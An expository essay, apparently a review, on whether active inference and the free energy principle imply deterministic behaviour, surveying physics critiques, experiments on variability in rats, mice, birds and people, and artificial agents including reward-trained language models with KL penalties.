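None of this requires random actions. Friston and Ao consider it an advantage that their agent explores without added randomness, and in their account action cancels chance deviations. The car follows a fixed rule based on its position, speed and satiety. Its actions are deterministic, as the critics would expect, but it doesn't settle in one place. A reward maximiser could behave the same way if its reward for parking fell as it became sated. The example therefore shows why a model should include bodily needs, but not why it should use free energy instead of reward.

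A deterministic agent need not repeat itself either. If the agent and its world have finitely many states, they must eventually enter a cycle. But a deterministic system with three or more continuous variables can be chaotic, staying within a limited region without ever returning to exactly the same state. Friston and Ao use the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, in several of their illustrations.

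### Where determinism enters the derivation

The steady-state argument concerns variational free energy, whereas the critics' proof concerns G. To derive G from physics, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single states and no longer assume a steady state. The larger the disturbances needed to produce a path, the less probable it is, so the most probable path is the one with no disturbances.

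They derive G only for what they call conservative particles, whose own states always follow this most probable path, though their surroundings can still be noisy. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) similarly assume a "precise agent", which responds deterministically to its environment. They justify this on the grounds that people are large enough to obey classical mechanics. Friston had argued in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* that random fluctuations become less important at larger scales.

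The derivation takes a course of action, a, and asks how surprising it is given the agent's history. Let s be the whole path of the surroundings and o the path of what the agent senses. Then

−ln P(a) = G(a) + E[ln P(o|s,a) − ln P(a|s,o)],

where every probability is also conditional on the agent's history. If s fixes both what the agent senses and what it does, both logarithms in the last term are ln 1, or zero. The surprise of a course of action then equals its expected free energy.

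This derivation therefore starts from the premise that an agent's responses contain no randomness, so it doesn't show that minimising free energy removes randomness from the agent's actions.

However, the formal premise is weaker than the phrase "responds deterministically" suggests. It refers to the whole path of the surroundings, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors with a weighted coin and takes the first door 60 per cent of the time. The room it ends up in shows which door it took, so the surroundings fix the action and the agent counts as precise.

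In this derivation, the preferred distribution C is the distribution of what actually happens, so C is 0.6 for the first room and 0.4 for the second. G is then 0.511 for the first door and 0.916 for the second, and taking exp(−G) gives back the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The formula also holds for an agent that always takes the first door, since C for the first room is then 1, G is 0 and the probability is 1. It is an identity for precise agents, however variable their behaviour.

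The formula fails for random actions that leave no trace. Suppose the night guard picks at random among ten buttons that do nothing and all feel the same. G is zero for each button, so the formula gives each button a probability of 1 instead of 0.1. The last term in the equation, which the derivation sets to zero, is 2.30 in this case.

Da Costa and colleagues then turn the description into an algorithm. The modeller supplies the agent's predictions and preferences, a program computes G, and the agent carries out the most probable next action. If C is 0.6 and 0.4, this agent takes the first door every time, so it doesn't reproduce the behaviour C came from. The collapse happens when the agent always takes the most probable action, because this turns a formula for how often an agent acts in a certain way into a rule for what it should do. To model data on real behaviour, Da Costa and colleagues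 recommend drawing actions at random from the computed probabilities instead, which avoids the collapse.

Da Costa and colleagues regard the caution of their simulated agent as an advantage. In a T-shaped maze where the wrong arm costs $1,000 per step, the agent always consults a cue before it enters an arm. They argue that avoiding possible large losses matters in applications such as robot-assisted surgery.

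The path formulation also bears on Kiefer's defence of variability, which relies on the entropy of an agent's beliefs about its own actions. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues include this entropy in their account of "strange" particles, whose internal states have no direct access to their actions and have to infer them. Their example is a fish that appears to search for food, although from its own point of view the water carries food to its mouth. The internal states of such a particle minimise generalised free energy, and its beliefs about action can be uncertain. But the actions still follow a path without noise, so uncertain beliefs don't produce random actions in this version of the physics.

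The assumption that large agents are free of noise is also questionable. Averaging cancels out many small independent disturbances, but a chaotic system amplifies them. If a disturbance doubles in size every second, one that starts at a millionth of the system's size will be as large as the system after about 20 seconds. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues expect conservative particles to be chaotic, so even a trace of noise could visibly affect their behaviour.

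### Objections to the physics

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies gaps in the original steady-state argument. Some papers define the Markov blanket by which states directly influence which others. Others define it by statistical independence, with inside and outside independent given the blanket's state. Counterexamples in the critique show that neither definition implies the other.

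For example, two neighbours might communicate only by leaving notes on a wall. Neither influences the other directly, but what one knows is still related to what the other knows, even after accounting for today's note, because both have read all the earlier notes.

Biehl and colleagues also show by counterexample that the original free energy lemma is false as stated. The lemma rewrites a system's motion as a descent on free energy. Some later papers restrict the circulating flow. Combined with the first definition of the blanket, this restriction would stop the sensory states from directly influencing the internal states, so it is doubtful whether the sensory states would still act as senses.

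Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that these objections don't affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. A reply from the theory's defenders, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), likewise places active inference outside the scope of the critique. The proof of determinism applies only to models that assume such an agent, so its target is different from that of these objections.

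Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the argument in linear, noisy systems weakly coupled to their surroundings, the simplest systems that could satisfy it. They found that its conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that met them needed a symmetry between perception and action that would be highly unusual in a living thing.

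Aguilera and colleagues also object that the argument averages a system's motion over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, which leaves out the history that determines what the system does next. The mass on the spring, for example, passes any given point as often to the left as to the right, so its average velocity there is zero, although it is moving on almost every pass. They conclude that, in the systems they studied, free energy gradients are uninformative about what an agent does. They compare the principle to the statement that a population maximises its fitness on average, which is of little help in predicting the behaviour of one animal.

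Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts the mathematics of this critique but not its conclusion. On average, a linear system settles to a fixed point, so the principle reveals little of interest about it. Sakthivadivel conjectures that a formulation in terms of paths would be informative about more complex systems. The example of the neighbours shows why paths could help. Today's note doesn't account for everything the two neighbours have in common, but the complete series of notes might.

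In the path formulation of Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, inside and outside are independent given the whole history of the blanket, and this follows directly from which states influence which. The step from independence to inference is less secure because it relies on a conjecture that each history of the blanket has its own most likely internal history.

Giving up the steady state also makes the theory easier to apply to organisms that develop. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly has no fixed distribution of states over its life. This is a particular difficulty for enactivism, the school of cognitive science that treats organisms as continually remaking themselves and their surroundings. The path formulation requires only that the rules of motion stay the same over the period under study. It could describe either the caterpillar or the butterfly, but would need a further account of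 how the rules change from one to the other.

Most of this criticism concerns whether a system's internal states can be said to infer external ones. The simpler point, that a restless system's long-run distribution is broad, requires only that a long-run distribution exists.

### Whether evidence could count against the principle

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology". Byrnes means that it follows from premises such as that an organism keeps its body intact, so it implies nothing that those premises don't already imply. The same is true of Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, yet physicists find it hard to do without. But Byrnes had yet to see a claim about how the brain works that was easier to understand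 with the free energy principle than without it.

Byrnes proposes a quiz about thermostats. Suppose two of them control one heater. Someone who thinks in terms of feedback can see that the room will stay near the lower setting if the heater runs only when both thermostats register cold, and near the higher setting if it runs when at least one does. One can also describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature and making the prediction come true, but this doesn't make the quiz easier. If C is the long-run distribution of temperatures, the modeller has to solve the problem some other way before writing C down.

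In the discussion that followed, one commenter said that Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of motion, would also fail most of Byrnes's tests. Byrnes answered that people who work on practical problems in physics keep running into Hamiltonian mechanics, whether or not they set out to use it. Another commenter agreed that the free energy principle is a tautology but argued that active inference is a substantive theory of agency that nobody could derive from the principle. If that is right, the failure of an active inference model wouldn't count against the principle, nor would the principle's truth support the model.

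*One person's modus ponens* (2022), which defends the principle against another critique, accepts that it is at its core a method of modelling. Evidence would then have to bear on the models built with it. Active inference as a whole is also very flexible. Da Costa and colleagues state that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues draw a parallel with the complete class theorem, by which, as they describe it, for any behaviour and preferences there are prior beliefs that make the behaviour optimal. Evidence can therefore count against a particular model whose preferences, dynamics and decision rule the modeller has stated in advance, but hardly against active inference models as a whole.

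A third commenter argued that the tautology is the purpose of the research, which is to define what an agent is. The proposed definition uses the statistics of the agent's boundary, which include both its actions and what it senses. If an agent varies its actions, that variability is part of its definition, and if it stopped varying them it would be a different agent. On this view, an agent can't collapse to a deterministic policy and remain the same agent, but only because an observer has already recorded how varied its actions are.

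### Physics or algorithm

Defenders of the principle can avoid the collapse claim by treating the principle as physics, where C describes whatever the system does, but for the same reason it then predicts little about behaviour. If they treat it as an algorithm with a fixed C, it makes definite predictions, including a deterministic policy if the agent minimises expected G exactly.

The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it may seem. No general framework predicts behaviour by itself. Hamiltonian mechanics can't predict how a pendulum will swing until somebody writes down the pendulum's energy, and nobody regards this as a defect. Defenders can fairly say that the principle has the same role and that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues haven't refuted any part of it.

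The critics can fairly answer that animals' variability still needs an explanation, and that a framework compatible with every degree of variability doesn't provide one. They are also right to judge active inference by the models that researchers build and run. But they mistakenly attribute the determinism of some of these models to the principle itself.

It is difficult to combine the advantages of both readings by measuring C in one setting and using it to predict behaviour in another, because the long-run distribution depends on both the agent and its setting. In the example of the mass on the spring, making the spring four times as stiff would halve the mass's typical distance from the centre without changing the mass itself.

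Similarly, the time an animal spends in each part of an enclosure depends on the layout as well as on the animal. To predict what it will do in a new enclosure, a researcher has to separate what the animal prefers from what its surroundings allow, and add a rule for how it chooses. The result is an algorithm, and the choice rule partly determines how varied its behaviour is.

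## Variability in animals and people

Suppose an animal has practised the same task for months, can see everything that matters and has nothing left to learn. If it minimises expected G exactly, it should take the same action whenever it is in the same state, unless several actions tie. A softmax agent should keep varying its choices, mostly between options with similar scores. A maximum occupancy agent should also keep varying them, except where a mistake would cut off its later choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that agents driven by novelty or prediction error lose interest in what they have learned, whereas maximum occupancy agents value varied futures "regardless of experience".

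Experiments can test whether choice stays random after long training, and whether the amount of randomness depends on the situation. Lasting randomness is hard to prove because nobody can observe an animal's whole state, including things like thirst. Researchers can more easily test the effect of the situation by changing the rewards, the evidence or the company an animal is in, and seeing whether its behaviour becomes more or less varied.

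### Errors on easy trials

Trained animals make some errors however clear the evidence is. Psychologists call these lapses and usually attribute them to inattention or clumsiness. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, studied them in 17 rats over 347,537 trials. On each trial, a rat put its nose in a central port and received a second of clicks, flashes or both, at 9 to 16 per second. The right port gave water if the rate was above 12.5 per second, and the left port did otherwise. The researchers fitted a curve to the rats' choices and used its flat ends to estimate how often the rats would err with perfectly clear evidence.

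The probability of a lapse, summed over fast and slow signals, was 0.06 with both clicks and flashes, 0.17 with flashes alone and 0.21 with clicks alone. Clumsiness should cause errors equally often in all three cases. Inattention could explain the difference if two signals hold a rat's attention better than one. To test this, the researchers combined informative clicks with flashes at 12 per second, so close to the boundary that the flashes were almost no help. These trials were as noticeable as ordinary trials with both signals, but the rats lapsed more often on them.

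Pisupati and colleagues then changed the reward on the right. Raising it from 24 to 36 microlitres of water reduced lapses on fast trials, and lowering it to 16 increased them. Lapses on slow trials stayed the same in both cases. If the rats had been ignoring the signal and guessing, those lapses should have changed too.

The researchers conclude that rats lapse because they are exploring. In their model, a rat is unsure how much each action is worth and chooses by a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest value. As a result, it explores more when it is less certain.

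Softmax choice with a fixed precision would also explain the effects of reward. Suppose a rat lapses on 10 per cent of fast trials and values water in proportion to its volume. Softmax then predicts lapses on about 4 per cent of fast trials with the larger drop and 19 per cent with the smaller one.

However, a fixed precision doesn't explain the rats' behaviour when the answer was obvious. On 6 per cent of trials in the reward experiment, a light marked the port with the water. The rats went to the wrong port on only about 1 per cent of these trials, and changing the reward didn't affect this rate. If lapses divide evenly between the two sides, a softmax model would need more than twice as much precision on these trials as on trials with clicks alone. So the rats' randomness depended on how sure they were as well as on how much water they could get.

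A maximum occupancy agent might show the same pattern if it was unsure which port had the water. Active inference agents that infer their own precision might show it too. But a preference for varied action doesn't by itself explain why the variation almost disappeared when a light showed the answer.

Lapses also became rarer with training, as expected if rats explore to learn. Pisupati and colleagues suggest that some exploration persists in an unchanging task because animals are used to a changing world and continue to allow for change. In support of this, trained rats kept responding to recent outcomes. After a rewarded choice on the right, they lapsed less often on trials where right was correct.

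*Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* reports similar evidence from two monkeys. Across 89 sessions, the monkeys' lapse rate correlated at 0.49 with how strongly a reward affected their next choice. They tended to learn more in sessions with more lapses, whereas tiredness or distraction should have made them lapse more and learn less.

### Mice in changing tasks

Mice also continue to make unpredictable choices after long practice. Le and colleagues (2023) used a task in which the correct choice changed from time to time but rewards did not depend on chance. A mouse could do well by repeating a rewarded choice and switching after an unrewarded one. Yet even expert mice lapsed often, and their switches were noisy and later than necessary.

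Beron, Neufeld and colleagues (2022), in *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making*, had mice choose between two ports whose chances of giving water changed over time. In one version of this kind of task, the better port gives water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after each trial there is a 2 per cent chance that the ports swap roles. After a long run of rewards on the left, an ideal observer would be 97 per cent sure that left was still the better port. One miss would lower this to 89 per cent, two in a row to 65 per cent and three to 33 per cent. An agent that always chose the port more likely to give water would therefore switch after exactly three misses.

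The mice were less regular. Their choices were almost certain at some points and seemed random at others. To predict them, Beron and colleagues needed a model with random choice and a tendency to repeat the last action. The mice still collected nearly as much water as possible.

In *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, Nicoletti and Celani (2026) inferred a mouse's decision rule from its choices and rewards alone. They used 126 sequences of trials with the probabilities given above, and tested the result on 33 others. Their models have a few internal states, each with its own probability of going left. In the three-state model, the mouse mostly goes left in the first state, mostly goes right in the second, and chooses almost at random in the third. Rewards move it towards one of the first two states, and misses move it towards the third.

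The randomness therefore depends on the situation, but it may be less than the model implies. Suppose a mouse has a fixed rule that depends on its last ten outcomes. A three-state model has to group many of those histories together, so the mouse will look random within each group. Adding a fourth state improved the predictions, but adding more helped little, which counts against a much more detailed rule based on past choices and rewards. The rule could also depend on thirst or tiredness, which the model doesn't include.

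In both tasks, the mice had good reason to keep checking for changes, so neither task can show whether their choices would stay random in an environment that never changed.

### Birds alone and in company

Some of the best evidence that variation in a practised skill depends on the situation comes from birdsong. An adult male's song varies more between renditions when he sings alone than when he sings to a female. In *Lesions of an avian basal ganglia circuit prevent context-dependent changes to song* (2006), Kao and Brainard studied the role of LMAN, a small forebrain area. LMAN is the output of a circuit through the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in learning and selecting movements.

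The researchers measured the fine structure of each syllable before and after destroying LMAN. Without LMAN, the birds' syllables varied no more when they sang alone than when they sang in courtship. The change was immediate and lasting. Other differences between the two settings remained, including differences in the order of syllables and in how many times a bird repeated its song motif, so LMAN controls only one kind of variability.

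*Basal ganglia circuits, social context, and song plasticity* describes how LMAN neurons in the intact brain fire precisely timed single spikes when a male sings to a female, and irregular bursts when he sings alone. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, used drugs to switch off LMAN in young zebra finches. The birds' songs quickly became much less variable, both in their sounds and in the order of those sounds, and the effect was reversible. Heston, Simon and colleagues (2018), in *Bidirectional scaling of vocal variability by an avian cortico‐basal ganglia circuit*, raised and lowered activity at two points in the song circuitry and got nearly opposite changes in the song.

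These results make it unlikely that the variation is just noise that the bird can't suppress. According to *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*, LMAN adds variability to the motor pathway and is needed for song learning. Young birds learn by trying out sounds and comparing them with a tutor's song. Kao and Brainard found that older birds' syllables were less variable and changed less with company, which fits a role for variability in learning. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues cite the babbling of human infants as behaviour that rewards don't easily explain, but babbling may also be a form of practice.

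The maximum occupancy principle fits part of this pattern, since a male bird risks little by varying his song in private. The principle less easily explains why he sings so precisely to a female, since a rejected male can still fly, feed and sing. A modeller could count mating and offspring among the bird's future paths, but would have to add this to the theory.

Active inference can produce the pattern with a deterministic policy. Suppose the bird chooses only how active LMAN is, and prefers a wide spread of sounds in practice and a narrow one in courtship. He minimises G by always choosing high activity when alone and low activity in company. His song still varies in each setting because the randomness comes after the choice. If the modeller instead treats each sound as an action, the same bird has a random policy. The recordings show where the randomness enters the song, but they don't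 determine which description to use.

### Evidence offered for active inference

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested a prediction of G in 20 hungry students. On each of 300 trials, a student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks from a set of six that the student neither strongly liked nor disliked. At the end, the student received a snack drawn at random from one of the chosen lotteries. On half of the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected value but different numbers of snacks.

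If people cared only about expected value, they would be close to indifferent on those trials. Under G, they should prefer the lottery with more snacks, because its outcome has higher entropy. The researchers fitted two models that were identical except that one included this entropy. They scored each model by how well it predicted the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

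| Model | Precision fitted to each person | Same precision for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value and outcome entropy | −4,680 | −5,171 |
| Expected value only | −4,957 | −5,167 |

With precision fitted to each person, the model with entropy led by 276 points and was better for 15 of the 20 students. One student accounted for 182 of those points, but an analysis that limits each student's influence also strongly favoured entropy. On trials where the models made clearly different predictions, people's choices matched the entropy model's predictions 75 per cent of the time. With the same precision for everyone, the two models' total scores were almost equal.

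These results are good evidence that most of the students liked lotteries with more snacks, but it is less clear that they were seeking entropy. All the snacks in a lottery were equally likely, so entropy rose whenever the number of snacks did, and the students may simply have liked seeing more items. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours and again tended to prefer the larger set. This shows that the preference doesn't depend on food, but entropy and number are still just as hard to separate.

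The experiment also doesn't test whether people vary their actions. Someone who always picked the lottery with more snacks would have zero action entropy on those trials, like the agent that always takes the coin-flip door. A maximum occupancy agent with a positive weight on next-state entropy would also prefer that lottery, so the results don't favour active inference over maximum occupancy.

They also don't show how precise people's choices are. The researchers allowed precision to range from 2 to 8, and the best estimates for seven of the 20 students were at one of these limits, so those estimates partly reflect the range the researchers chose.

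In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues tested variational free energy in cultures of rat neurons. They generated 32 patterns of electrical pulses from two hidden sources that switched on and off at random. Half of the inputs followed one source 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, while the rest did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one source and others mainly to the other.

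The researchers estimated what the networks initially expected from the first ten sessions, then predicted how the connections would change if learning reduced free energy. Across 30 cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and the predictions captured over 80 per cent of the responses in the final session. Drugs that made the neurons more excitable and drugs that made them less excitable both disrupted learning, as the model had predicted for networks that wrongly expected a source to be usually on or usually off.

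*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures carry out variational inference. The researchers used data from ten sessions to predict 90 others, which is a stronger test than fitting a model after the fact. But the cultures' responses didn't affect the pulses they received, so the cultures had nothing to choose. The experiment supports the theory's account of perception and learning without testing whether agents settle on fixed actions.

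### People who spend unevenly

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of maximum occupancy in animals or people. The closest experiment comes from the group that proposed the principle. In *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*, Vidal, Damiani and colleagues (2025) had 40 people play a game about buying apricots. In each round, a player could spend coins on samples from up to 20 suppliers before placing a large order with one of them. The coins had to last for 10 or 20 rounds, and players had an average of two, three or four coins per round.

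When most suppliers were good, the best plan was to spend the same amount in every round. When most were poor and coins were scarce, it was better to skip some rounds and sample more in others. Across all conditions, players departed from even spending in 40 per cent of rounds, more often than the best plan required. This reduced their winnings by only about 3 per cent.

Much of this variation was deliberate. Players still had coins left in 84 per cent of the rounds they skipped, and they spent more just after a low-spending round than just before one. Someone who saves now to spend later may be following a fixed plan that depends on how many coins remain, so uneven spending doesn't show that choices were random.

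Vidal and colleagues then fitted models in which players valued reward, useful information and varied spending, and disliked leaving an order to chance. The best models for both kinds of market included a bonus for variety. But this kind of bonus leads to softmax choice, so we can't tell from the data whether a player seeks variety or just chooses imprecisely. The bonus also applies to the spread of amounts within a block, whereas an agent following the maximum occupancy principle values the entropy of its future paths. The results are compatible with the principle but don't test what is distinctive about it.

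### Telling the explanations apart

At least five explanations could account for variability that outlasts training. They make different predictions about what should increase or reduce it.

| Explanation | What should change the variability |
|---|---|
| Keeping future paths open | It falls when a mistake would limit later choices |
| Noise in neurons | It changes with the state of the circuit, even when nothing about the task changes |
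| Belief that the world may change | It rises after a surprise and falls as the task proves stable |
| Being hard to predict | It rises when a rival exploits regular behaviour |
| Finite precision | It falls when one option becomes clearly better |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Noise in neurons is a mechanism, and an animal may use it for any of the other purposes, as birds seem to use LMAN for practice. In *Distinct Sources of Deterministic and Stochastic Components of Action Timing Decisions*, Murakami, Shteingart and colleagues (2018) found separate sources in rodents' frontal cortex for the predictable and random parts of decisions about when to act, but finding a source of noise doesn't settle what the noise is for.

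Uncertainty combined with a belief in change is the best supported explanation for the rats' lapses. It accounts for the effects of the signals, the rewards and the light, and for the slow decline with training. Pisupati and colleagues suggest testing the belief in change by altering the rewards without warning and measuring how quickly animals adjust. Animals that lapse more should adjust faster. Another test would be to keep a simple task unchanged for much longer than usual. If the animals' choices stayed random after they had stopped responding to recent outcomes, a belief in change would be a poor explanation.

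Unpredictability helps against an opponent, as it did for the footballer facing a goalkeeper. In *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, Aloor, Sit and colleagues trained mice to play against an opponent that exploited patterns in their choices and rewards. The same mice could also play an opponent that ignored these patterns. If mice vary their choices to avoid exploitation, they should become more regular against the second opponent, at least once they have learned the difference. If they stayed as random as before, the cause could be a fixed habit that evolved under pressure from predators, which would be hard to tell apart from noise.

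Finite precision is difficult to measure when an animal chooses between certain outcomes, because stronger preferences have the same effect as higher precision. Lotteries avoid this problem if the theory of G is correct. Suppose that someone likes four snacks equally and chooses between one of them for certain and a random draw from all four. The difference in G is ln 4 however much the person likes the snacks, so the odds of choosing the draw are 4 to the power k, where k is the precision. A person with a precision of 1 should choose the draw 80 per cent of the time, and one with a precision of 2 should choose it 94 per cent of the time. Researchers could then check whether the same k predicts how variable that person's other choices are.

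One could test maximum occupancy by offering rats the earlier choice between rooms with different numbers of exits, all leading to equally good places. If the first room had one exit and the second had four, a maximum occupancy agent with a discount factor close to 1 would choose the second room about 80 per cent of the time. A rat whose choices varied only because of noise or imprecision would enter each room equally often.

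The rat might also prefer more exits because it expected some to close. The experiment would therefore need rats with long experience of exits that never closed. If these rats still preferred the room with four exits and kept using all of them, that would be evidence that they value having several paths available. It would count against models in which agents minimise only expected G or add randomness one choice at a time, but not against models in which agents draw whole action sequences at random.

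## Artificial agents and language models

Researchers must infer an animal's decision rule from its behaviour, but they can read an artificial agent's rule in its code. Two recent active inference systems carry out the best plan they find, so any randomness in their choices comes from the search for that plan. Language models normally sample their answers from a probability distribution. Training them for reward alone removes this randomness, for much the same reason that minimising expected G removes it from an agent's actions.

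### Two agents that learn their own models

Nuijten and de Vries built an agent that starts with no knowledge of how its world works. Depending on the task, it has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, drive an underpowered car up a hill, swing a two-jointed arm above a line, or swing a pole on a cart upright. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so the agent can't tell from the reward where the goal is until it gets close.

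Neural networks turn the agent's state and action into a set of features, and a last layer uses these to predict what happens next. The agent keeps a probability distribution over that layer's weights, so it can use a simple formula to calculate how much information it can expect to gain from each step. After one episode with the pendulum, the typical information gain was 0.105 in states the agent had not visited and 0.038 in those it had.

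To plan, the agent simulates a course of action and adjusts it to lower the expected surprise minus the information gain. The plan allows some spread around each action, but the objective doesn't reward that spread, because the correction for planning cancels the bonus for varied action. The agent then carries out the most probable action, without added noise, and plans again.

The table gives the share of the tenth episode that each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten runs. The rival planner is PETS, which models the world with several neural networks. The researchers tuned its exploration bonus separately for each task.

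| Task | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS with bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Car on a hill | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Two-jointed arm | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Pole on a cart | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

On the first three tasks, the agent without information terms did worse than random action. When the goal was beyond the reach of its plans, all plans had the same score. This planner improves a plan by following the slope of the score, and equal scores have no slope, so the agent stayed near its starting point, although in theory a tie leaves an agent free to wander. The full agent visited 58 per cent of the pendulum's possible states, compared with 26 per cent for the agent without them. An agent can therefore explore widely without choosing its actions at random.

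*AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that learns simple video games without neural networks. It divides each image into objects, sorts them into types and learns a set of typical motions, such as falling or bouncing. If no existing category fits an observation well, it adds a new one.

AXIOM considers 512 plans at a time, each 32 steps long. About half are exploratory random sequences, and most of the rest come from a distribution that favours plans similar to the agent's best recent plans. The agent scores each plan by predicted reward and information gain, then carries out the first action of the best one. The paper defines a plan's probability by a softmax on G, but the agent doesn't sample its plan from those probabilities.

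The researchers compared AXIOM with two strong neural-network agents, BBF and DreamerV3, over 10,000 steps in each of ten games. AXIOM collected more reward than both in six games, tied with the better of them in two and did worse than both in two. The paper overstates these results when it describes AXIOM's scores as higher or on a par in every game. In a driving game, for example, AXIOM scored −49, while the other two agents scored −37 and −45.

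Removing the information term raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The term sometimes led the agent into informative situations that carried penalties. The designers chose games that don't require difficult exploration, whereas Nuijten and de Vries's agent had to find a goal without hints.

Removing the information terms from these agents left the rule for choosing actions unchanged. The rival agents differ from them in many other ways. These comparisons therefore don't show whether sampling actions would have helped or hurt. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* still uses sampling, specifying a model in which the course of action comes from a softmax on G.

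### When random action helps

Nuijten and de Vries call random action and rewards for entropy "proxies" for exploration, because they make an agent less predictable so that it might reach somewhere new. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning rewards entropy directly. Soft actor-critic, a widely used version, trains two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates the reward and entropy that will follow each action, and the actor learns to choose actions with probabilities close to a softmax of those estimates.

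Nuijten and de Vries tested soft actor-critic, among other methods. In the tenth episode, it never reached the goal on three of the tasks and spent 8 per cent of its time at the goal on the fourth. But this isn't good evidence against random exploration, because methods that learn without a model of the world usually need far more than ten episodes. Nuijten and de Vries let the algorithm choose actions at random during training to help it learn, then scored the finished policy on its average action, without randomness.

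Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train their four-legged robot, with variety as the goal rather than a way of learning to do something else. A program can list every state and action on a grid, but the robot has too many possible movements for that. It shows that the maximum occupancy principle can still work in such cases.

Continuous actions also create a difficulty, because their entropy depends on the width of their range and can be negative. On a grid, action entropy is never below zero, so a living agent always does at least as well as a dead one. If a motor's setting can vary evenly between −1 and 1, its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the robot has to keep the setting within a quarter of that range, the entropy is −0.69, which is lower than the zero for death. Measuring the same setting on a scale from −100 to 100 would add 4.6 to both numbers. The designer's choice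 of units can therefore affect how hard the robot tries to survive, unless the designer adjusts the value of death to match.

Random action is also useful against an opponent who adapts, as in the penalty example. Someone with a copy of a deterministic agent can predict exactly what it will do.

A wrong model is a third reason to consider randomness, since a deterministic agent may repeat a mistake until its model changes. Nuijten and de Vries's agent retrains its model every 100 steps, so it can't learn from an observation that contradicts the model until the next retraining. They also tested a cart with walls close by. Their model assumes smooth motion and can't represent a sudden collision. Steps involving the wall made up 18 per cent of the data but 62 per cent of the error in the cart's predicted speed, and none of the methods they tried succeeded in any of six runs. Random action may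 stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it doesn't enable a model that assumes smooth motion to represent collisions.

### Reliability and audit

For many machines, a deterministic policy is an advantage. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous action once in every 1,000 visits to some state. If a tester puts it in that state 1,000 times, there is a 37 per cent chance that the tester never sees the action. A deterministic agent needs only one trial for each state and set of beliefs. Recording an agent's random numbers lets an auditor replay its past decisions, but it doesn't make rare future ones easier to find. The drawback of determinism is that every copy of the agent makes the same mistake in the same situation.

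Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference agents are unusually easy to explain, because an observer can inspect their beliefs, preferences and predictions and trace how these led to an action. How true this is depends on how the agent represents the world. AXIOM's model can produce a map of where the agent expects reward or punishment. Nuijten and de Vries's agent has explicit preferences, but the numbers in its learned internal description of the world have no fixed meaning.

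### Training language models for reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers first train it to imitate text, then usually fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human judgements or automatic checks. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if average reward is the only goal, the best policy always gives the answer y with the highest reward. The average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), is linear in the policy π, like the objective in the proof about G. A more accurate reward or better exploration wouldn't prevent this, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average.

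The usual remedy is a KL penalty for departing from the original model, π₀. This is KL control with the original model as the default policy, so the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where λ is the price of departing and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximising the reward minus the penalty is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), so training becomes a matter of matching π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

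Suppose a user asks for a city to visit. The original model outputs Paris 60 per cent of the time, Rome 30 per cent, Oslo 5 per cent and an insult the remaining 5 per cent. The reward is 1 for Paris or Oslo, 1.1 for Rome and 0 for an insult.

| Policy | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Insult | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
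| λ = 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.1, the insults almost disappear and the model still recommends all three cities.

### Why the proof doesn't apply here

The divergence that a language model minimises includes the entropy of its own policy:

KL(π‖π*) = −Σ π(y) ln π*(y) − H(π).

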